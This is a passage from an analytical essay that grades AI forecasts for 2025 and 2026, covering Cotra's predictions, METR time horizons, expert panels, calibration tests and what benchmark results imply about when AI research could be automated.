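Time horizons are harder to grade because there are two versions of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems fairer for grading a public forecast because readers saw the graph, though the higher one is more useful for judging the model.

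The group also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. This was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so the finding partly reflects a change of opinion. The available measurements conflicted. In a METR trial, programmers worked more slowly when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding.

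In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70 to 90%. This was higher than the first grade, but the two are not directly comparable because the group had dropped its old predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025, including SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and for computing power in late 2025. The scenario's largest error by then was predicting more public concern about AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group was using. Its account of China in mid-2026 also looked wrong, since there was no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects.

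The scenario has fallen further behind actual revenue. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario projected $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic actually had about $65 billion.

The group graded its own work. It judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but those verdicts leave a lot of room for interpretation. One reader objected that the scenario had said companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. Self-grading can also be generous. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It scored this as a hit because a model called Kimi K3 led one ranking for web development in July,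 though it noted that this was not an overall lead.

### Cotra's numbers for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published medians for the end of the year, most of them with a 20th and an 80th percentile.

| Quantity | Value when she forecast | Her median (20th to 80th percentile) | Latest value by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | About 12 hours in February, since then very uncertain |
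| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 |
| FrontierMath, original problems | about 41% | about 80% | 94% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | Roughly $115 billion or more |
| Americans who call technology the most important problem | 1% | 2% (1% to 7%) | Awaiting the December poll |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points (−10 to +8) | Awaiting a comparable poll |

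Her ECI forecast extended the index's trend of 15.5 points a year, from 154 to 169.5. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That is five points above her median, or about four months of progress at the old rate. She gave no interval for the index, so we can't tell how unlikely she thought a score this high was.

Cotra's FrontierMath forecast was also based on an ECI of 169, which implied a score of 85%. She lowered that to about 80% because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top. According to Todd, the best score was already 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's analyst had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, when he thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. That was far too high for December 2025, although the best score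 had passed 75% nine months later.

The revenue total is less certain because the companies count sales differently. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion from September gives $115 billion, without xAI. But Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Counted the same way, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $70 billion in September, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026). That would bring the total to about $135 billion. Either total is above Cotra's median and well inside her interval.

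She mistakenly described her forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for growth in 2025. It is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, which may have been less accurate than the figure she published.

### Ten tasks, five of them expected

Cotra listed five tasks that she expected AI to master during 2026 and five that she thought would probably still be out of reach at the end of the year. She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected to get roughly eight of the ten right.

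| Field | Expected by the end of 2026 | Not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon, or a similar game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player |
| Organising | Run a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry |
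| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as some of her favourites |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference |

The AI would have to do the video and game-design tasks from a one-paragraph prompt. Cotra said that where a proper test would cost too much, she would rely on the judgement of friends who know current AI well, so some final rulings will be opinions.

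The forecast about a mathematics paper has almost certainly failed. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November. Alpöge guided the early stages, so that proof might not count as work done from scratch. But very likely at least one of the hundreds of other results met the forecast's standard, which professional mathematicians meet every month.

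The failure rate of one in five matches what Cotra expected, so her calibration is fine so far. The size of the surprise doesn't affect her score. She gave about a 20% chance to AI writing a publishable paper, and a barely publishable one would have lowered her score exactly as much as the Riemann hypothesis result did. Those results also leave little doubt that AI can solve very hard Olympiad problems, but the Olympiad forecast concerns one particular problem and must be judged separately.

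There is less evidence on the creative tasks. The State of AI Report describes a short film made with AI, *Thanksgiving Day*, that won a public vote at the Frame Forward festival before the cinema chain AMC declined to show it. It is much easier for people to make a film with AI tools than for AI to make one from a single paragraph. In November, Mowshowitz still considered AI remarkably bad at writing, which fits Cotra's doubts about high-quality text games.

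### Why the time horizon became hard to measure

In January, Cotra forecast that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but she abandoned that figure within two months. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she had raised that to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She guessed instead that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

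METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks.

When a test includes few long tasks, its data can fit very different estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, because they barely show how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of its odds of success by 0.6. Its horizon would be about 13 hours. If it instead succeeded on 70% of the eight-hour tasks, a difference of about two tasks out of 19, its horizon would be 21 hours. If the logarithm of its odds also fell half as fast, its horizon would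 be 57 hours.

New tasks would help, but they would also change what METR is measuring, so a 24-hour horizon on them might not be the quantity that Cotra forecast in January.

Very long tasks pose a deeper problem for measuring time horizons because they can be divided into shorter ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely split up month-long projects. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into pieces of that size might complete projects of almost any length, so its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. One of Cotra's METR colleagues suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Cotra doubted that the division would work perfectly, since splitting up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

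The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer than the 50% horizon because it falls on shorter tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May. If the 50% horizon also doubled, from 12 hours to 24, it reached Cotra's original median more than seven months early. This comparison is rough because the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

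### The expert panel was too cautious

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has made several forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that already have a result, or nearly so.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
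| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |

All four forecasts were too low or seem likely to prove too low. The worst miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. The problems on the platform change over time, which may explain the difference.

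The time-horizon forecasts were much closer. Panelists expected the record to double over eight months, and it doubled in under three weeks. But Anthropic already had the stronger model when they answered, so much of that error was about what AI could already do. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the horizon doubled every six months from 3.1 hours in May, it would reach eight hours around January 2027.

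AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Todd, who had just joined the panel, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. It happened about a year later. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving such a problem was around 2054. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

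Todd looked for the causes of his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated all benchmark points as equally hard to gain. When scores follow an S-shaped curve, the odds of success are a better guide to progress than points. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and the same improvement would raise a score of 10% to about 18%. A forecaster who adds two points each time will badly underestimate progress until the score passes the middle of the range.

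He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track in October. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. That was easier to forecast, but still useful, since some people had expected major disruption by now.

### Carlini's test of overconfidence

A forecaster's median can be wrong without the forecaster being careless, if they gave a wide enough range. Nicholas Carlini (2024) set out to test this in *You should forecast the future of AI*. He posed about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For about half, readers gave the probability of a yes-or-no event. For the rest, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. They could skip any question, and Carlini offered to email them every January from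 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions were doing.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed the answers eleven weeks later. It was too early to grade them, but he could already show that many people were overconfident. One question asked what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Each person gave a range and claimed to be 90% sure it would contain the answer, but no more than half of the ranges could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. He saw the same overconfidence on every question.

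The argument works because people can't all be right if their ranges don't overlap. Suppose one person answers 10 to 40%, another 50 to 80% and a third 85 to 99%. No result can fall in more than one of these ranges, so at least two of the people will be wrong, however good their reasons. More generally, if no possible result lies in more than half of the ranges, then the ranges have, on average, at most a 50% chance of containing the answer, whatever probabilities one assigns to the possible results. Being unsure about AI didn't protect people from this error, though anyone could have been sure of including the answer by giving a range of 0 to 100%.

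The entrants in AI Digest's survey did far better than Carlini's respondents, with 77% of their 80% intervals containing the result. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two to five, and the survey included recent scores they could start from. Most entrants also skipped the intervals, so those who gave them may have been unusually careful, whereas Carlini's respondents had to choose a range to answer at all. His findings are therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence in forecasts several years ahead than in forecasts one year ahead.

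### Whether the errors keep the same direction

AI Digest's entrants and *AI 2027* both expected public concern to grow faster than it did, so the errors on this question have so far been in the same direction. Most revenue forecasts have been too low in both years, but Todd's median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, which he made after seeing how fast revenue could grow, will probably be too high.

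In 2025, Cotra and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on benchmarks, while AI Digest's median entrant was about right overall. In 2026, Cotra underestimated benchmark progress, using a method that followed the trend. The AI Futures Project also found in early 2026 that AI coding agents were improving faster than it had expected.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depends on who made them. AI Digest's entrants mostly expected human-level machines by around 2030, and their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were good. LEAP's experts expected slower progress, and their forecasts were too low. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most public predictions about that year had overestimated AI. It adds that people who expect a lot from AI are more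 likely to make bold predictions about the near future.

Some forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still have been right to doubt how much benchmarks show about practical use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real work than METR's measure suggests. He writes that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is some of the most relevant evidence for forecasting automated research, but it covers only a few months. However, customers have paid far more for AI than most forecasters expected, which suggests greater practical value.

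Correcting Cotra's 2026 forecasts for her 2025 errors would have made them worse. Her 2025 benchmark forecasts were too high, so the correction would have lowered her 2026 ECI forecast of 169, which was already below the eventual record of 174. Her 2025 revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8. Raising her 2026 forecast of $110 billion by the same factor would have given nearly $200 billion, much further from the $115 billion to $135 billion that the companies seem to have reached.

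## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to distant dates

Cotra came third in a contest about events no more than 13 months away, and none of the questions were about when AI would automate AI research. Her result is a reason to believe her forecasts about automated research only if it reflects skill and that skill carries over to longer periods. Besides predicting benchmark scores, she would also have to know which scores would mean that AI can do research.

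The contest is moderate evidence of skill. Under the assumptions used earlier, the best estimate puts Cotra about 1.2 standard deviations above the average entrant. How much of that advantage applies to automated research depends on *c*, the correlation between people's skill at predicting next year's benchmarks and their skill at dating automation:

estimated skill at dating automation = c × 1.2

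If *c* is 0.5, she would be 0.6 standard deviations above average, at about the 73rd percentile of entrants. If it is 0.2, she would be at about the 59th. Nobody has measured *c*, because that would require scored forecasts from the same people on both short questions and distant dates.

### Accurate forecasters disagree about long-run risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was partly meant to test whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

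So nobody can argue from this tournament that the best forecasters think the risk is either high or low. But forecasters who are accurate on short questions could still be better at judging long-run risk. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%. Three accurate forecasters say 4%, 5% and 6%, while three poor ones say 1%, 5% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, although the accurate group's individual estimates are closer to the truth. Comparing the spread of each group's estimates would be a better way to detect this.

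Luck in the short-run scores also weakens any correlation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √r

The 38 questions covered several fields, so luck on them was probably less correlated than in a contest about AI alone. If the correlation between questions was 0.1 and the noise ratio was again ten, the reliability of the scores, *r*, would be about 0.45. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would then appear as 0.20. The institute would probably have noticed that, because with 169 participants chance alone produces correlations of around 0.08 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.07, which the institute could easily have missed.

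The participants were also a select group of superforecasters and experts. Height is a poor predictor of who will do best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Skill may likewise explain little of the difference between people chosen for being skilled or well informed.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view, since they thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, the result will be only slight evidence for the superforecasters' view, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%.

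### Short and long timelines did equally well in 2025

AI Digest's survey asked entrants when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that entrants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, with a gap of 0.073 points. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

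These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 points in favour of the earlier group to 0.24 points in favour of the later one. Scores varied between individuals by very roughly 0.8 points, so neither group can have had a large advantage in 2025.

The tie may partly reflect how 2025 turned out. People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so uniformly fast progress would probably have favoured them, but some results were above the overall median forecast and others were below it.

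The survey is also a poor test of the view that HLMI is several decades away. Ninety per cent of entrants expected it by 2040, so "after 2030" usually meant the 2030s. Only about 40 people expected it after 2040.

### What "on track for 2030" assumes

The median entrant expected HLMI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. AI Futures Project says this would "naively" indicate that the world is approximately on track for HLMI in 2030. The inference depends on entrants knowing how benchmark scores relate to human-level machines, which the contest did not test.

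Suppose one entrant thinks machines will match human workers two years after they master these benchmarks, and another thinks it will take 25 years. Both could have forecast 40% on FrontierMath, and the result of 40.7% would make both look excellent. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds between two such views:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the short view / chance of the result on the long view)

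Benchmark results are evidence about timelines only to the extent that people with short and long timelines expected different scores. If both groups gave a result the same chance, it doesn't change the odds between their views. If people with short timelines gave it a 30% chance and people with long timelines gave it 20%, someone who began at even odds would now put the short view at 60%.

The remark also depends on which questions are considered. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, so the same reasoning would suggest that HLMI will arrive earlier than forecast, while the slow growth of public concern would suggest that it will arrive later. Revenue is arguably more closely related to HLMI, since customers pay for work they find useful, but a company can earn a great deal from AI that still needs supervision.

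Even the milestone is slightly unclear. AI Futures Project describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, but the definition Epoch AI quotes seems to include physical work too. If robots take longer to develop than software, an entrant who answered 2030 under the wider definition should expect the cognitive milestone before 2030.

### From benchmark scores to real work

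Epoch AI gives a real example of two people who differ mainly about what benchmarks mean. At the time of the exchange Epoch cites, Eli Lifland expected artificial general intelligence around 2031. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that it is several decades away. Erdil could expect fast progress on benchmarks and still hold this view if he thinks high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace human workers.

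*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes an older AI Futures Project method, "benchmarks-and-gaps", that makes the same disagreement explicit. The method starts with a forecast of when AI will reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to get from that AI to one that can handle real tasks at the leading company. If two people expect AI to reach the ceiling in 2027, but one adds two years and the other adds 25, their dates are 2029 and 2052. The 2025 contest scored forecasts of progress towards the ceiling but could not score the added years.

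There are good reasons to think the added time is more than zero. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary work. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well. Epoch AI finds the same weakness in RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick feedback and rarely require an AI to do several things in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

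Results also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI noted that the leading models' horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes when the required rate rose from 50% to 80%, and that real work often requires 95% or more. Making tasks four times shorter therefore improved the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the odds kept improving in proportion, a 95% success rate, or 19:1, would require tasks 19 times shorter, or about three minutes long. This pattern may not hold at such high success rates, but a forecast based on the one-hour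 figure could mislead someone who needs reliable work.

METR has tried to test judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) included longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI, which is part of METR's own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. But they judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is improving at this work too, though two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to establish a trend.

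### What OpenAI and Google measured at work

Since September 2026, companies have published figures on how often AI completes tasks that their own researchers give it. Ramez Naam used these figures to criticize benchmark trends. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

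Naam compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates implied horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave them at about threefold and fourfold. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. A gap of fixed size would therefore delay automation by a couple of years at most, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing.

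The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him more on one measure than on another. *Research acceleration* reports success rates for two ranges of task length. The horizons in the next table are rough estimates calculated from those rates. They assume that METR's type of curve applies and that typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
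| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. AI became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizon would take about 11 years to reach a 40-hour week at the slower rate, or about three years if it began to double every five months. Two success rates per month are too few to determine the curve, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours, so the calculation mainly shows how much the timeline depends on whether we use the 50% or the 80% horizon.

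The mix of tasks may explain some of the unreliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If AI fails at certain kinds of task regardless of length, shortening the tasks will not bring the average up to 80%.

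Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to AI, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices might account for part of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit AI, which would make progress look faster than it was. They may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress.

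In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cites Naam's chart against a critic who argued that trends in METR's measure, the ECI and RE-Bench point to very short timelines. Others can answer that AI may speed up research greatly even if it rarely finishes a task unaided, because a person can check its work and discard the failures. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

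METR published evidence of such a speed-up about two weeks before Naam's article. After 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, it concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

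Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

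METR's result is also a small test of whether knowing about benchmarks helps people predict AI's effects on research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Few people know more about AI's measured abilities, yet they seem to have underestimated its effect at Anthropic. The evidence that Greenblatt's forecast was too low is not conclusive, because his upper figure matches the bottom of METR's interval and METR's total includes causes other than AI.

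Naam and METR could both be right. An AI that can be trusted to work alone for only 16 minutes may still double the pace of a company whose staff supervise it. But fully automated research requires the reliability that Naam finds lacking, or at least AI that can find and correct its own mistakes.

### Biological Anchors as a longer test

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence. Its median estimate was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report's assumptions with later data.

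Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra made five guesses at how many a human-level AI would need, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them into a weighted average. She then forecast the growth of "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If growth were constant, the wait would be:

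years = ln(required increase) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Much of her forecast held up. Spending on computing and the price of each operation changed at close to the rates she expected, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Astral Codex Ten also credits her with seeing that more computing would keep producing better AI when many of her contemporaries doubted it.

Her largest error was on algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's later data showed it tripling each year. If the amount of computing grows 3.6-fold a year, her assumption gives total growth of about 4.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI's figure gives 10.7-fold. A gap that would take 15 years to close at the lower rate would take just under ten at the higher one. This shows how one input can move a distant date by years, but it is not a forecast, because no company can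 increase its spending at such rates forever.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models. It implied that the computing needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that this overstated progress towards human-level AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test. Her figure of 30% a year corresponds to halving every 32 months, while the yearly tripling that Epoch AI found corresponds to halving in less than eight months.

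Cotra's reason for slowing the trend in 2020 was sensible, but she corrected it in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the 2012 benchmark, while the most advanced AI still had much more room to improve. Naam, like Cotra, argues that progress on a clean benchmark overstates progress outside it. Her mistake doesn't refute his direct measurements, but it shows why we shouldn't assume that every correction to a benchmark trend should lengthen a timeline.

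Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox's 2025 review found that Davidson, too, had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Because the two models shared this faulty input, their agreement was weak evidence for either date.

Cotra's median of around 2050 is not yet wrong, since it left a 50% chance of an earlier date, but Astral Codex Ten no longer considers it plausible. Her report's inputs are easier to judge. They cover about five years, so they are more relevant to a distant forecast than one year of benchmark scores. They suggest that she is good at extending trends backed by plenty of data and at recognising where her data are thin. She wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any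 other main part of the model.

Given that warning, a reader in 2020 could have allowed for a much wider range of dates. Estimates of the time between high benchmark scores and automated research now need similar caution, because there is so little data. OpenAI's published monthly success rates go back only to January 2026.

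## What it means to say that automated AI research cannot be ruled out

In March 2026, Cotra wrote that she no longer saw "any solid trend" showing that automated AI research would not happen soon. At the time, she thought there was about a 10% chance that it would happen by the end of the year. Quoting only the remark about trends could make her sound far more confident that it would happen soon than she was.

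### How Cotra reached 10%

In January, Cotra first published her 10% probability that the leading company would reach her full automation milestone by 31 December. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that if a company had dismissed its technical staff then, its progress would have more or less stopped. She imagined that after full automation, people might still choose broad research goals, each worth several person-years of work, and leave thousands of AI agents to pursue them.

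She also gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the same date. Such an AI could do AI research, so almost all of that 5% must be included in her 10%. She thought this would most likely happen if AI research was automated in mid-2026 and very rapid progress followed. So about half of her 10% depended on automation arriving well before the deadline.

A few other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. By 5 March she thought it was about right again. Keeping the same number was a slight increase, because 50 of the 351 days in her forecast had passed. If automation had been equally likely on every day, the remaining chance would have been

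1 − 0.9^(301/351) ≈ 8.6%

She presumably thought that automation was more likely late in the year than early, in which case the increase was even smaller.

### How the ceiling disappeared

Forecasters had reason to think automation was years away because of METR's time horizons. At the old rate of slightly under two doublings a year, the 50% horizon would have been somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. A working month is about 160 hours, or about three more doublings, so AI would not have reached month-long tasks until the second half of 2028. Anyone who thought automating research would require AI to do month-long tasks could treat that as the earliest plausible date for it.

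METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon no longer supported such a ceiling, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At two doublings a year, the horizon would reach 160 hours in the summer of 2028 if it started at 5.3 hours, or by October 2026 if it started at 66.

AI agents had also completed some precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but Cotra notes in her March post on Planned Obsolescence that they were better than most people had expected.

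Her argument that AI agents could split up long projects gave further reason to doubt the ceiling. AI managers might be able to assign the pieces to AI workers and keep records so thorough that no single agent has to understand the whole project. Human teams rarely document their work that well, but AI agents are cheaper and more patient.

She doubted this partly because people on a team do better work when they understand its wider purpose, which is hard to write down in a list of tasks. Some work may also be difficult to divide, such as a mathematician's year of attempts at one hard conjecture.

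She also wrote on Planned Obsolescence that predicting even full automation of software engineering in 2026 would require an aggressive reading of the evidence. AI research takes judgement and creativity as well, and AI still seemed worse at these than human researchers. She thought automation was much more likely within three or five years than within one.

These doubts help to explain why she stayed at 10%. Suppose there was a 30% chance that AI would fully automate software engineering in 2026, and a one-in-three chance that it would then also have the judgement to run research. The overall chance would be 10%. The argument about splitting projects could raise the 30%, but it has little bearing on judgement.

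One weakness of this argument is that forecasters can lose an upper limit on AI progress simply because a test has become too easy to measure the best models. If METR had built dozens of 200-hour tasks in 2025, and Opus 4.6 had failed nearly all of them, forecasters might still have had a solid trend to cite. Cotra had evidence that AI was improving faster than she had expected, but the change in March was also partly due to the lack of a good way to measure the best models. Poor measurement should make a forecaster less certain about both fast and slow timelines.

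### No ceiling, a real chance and a likely event

People who say that automated AI research "cannot be ruled out" may mean that no evidence limits how soon it could happen, that its probability is too high to ignore, or even that it is likely. In March, Cotra believed that there was no such limit and gave automation in 2026 about a 10% chance, so she did not consider it likely.

The absence of a ceiling doesn't show that automated AI research is likely enough to worry about. Geologists may be unable to rule out a volcano erupting this year, but if it has erupted ten times in the last 10,000 years, the chance is only about 0.1%. Automated AI research has no past cases to count, so forecasters have to rely more on judgement, and their probabilities vary more.

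Losing a ceiling can still change a forecast a good deal. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the time-horizon trend is a reliable guide. If it is, she gives automation this year a 0.1% chance, and if it isn't, she gives it 10%. Her overall probability is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

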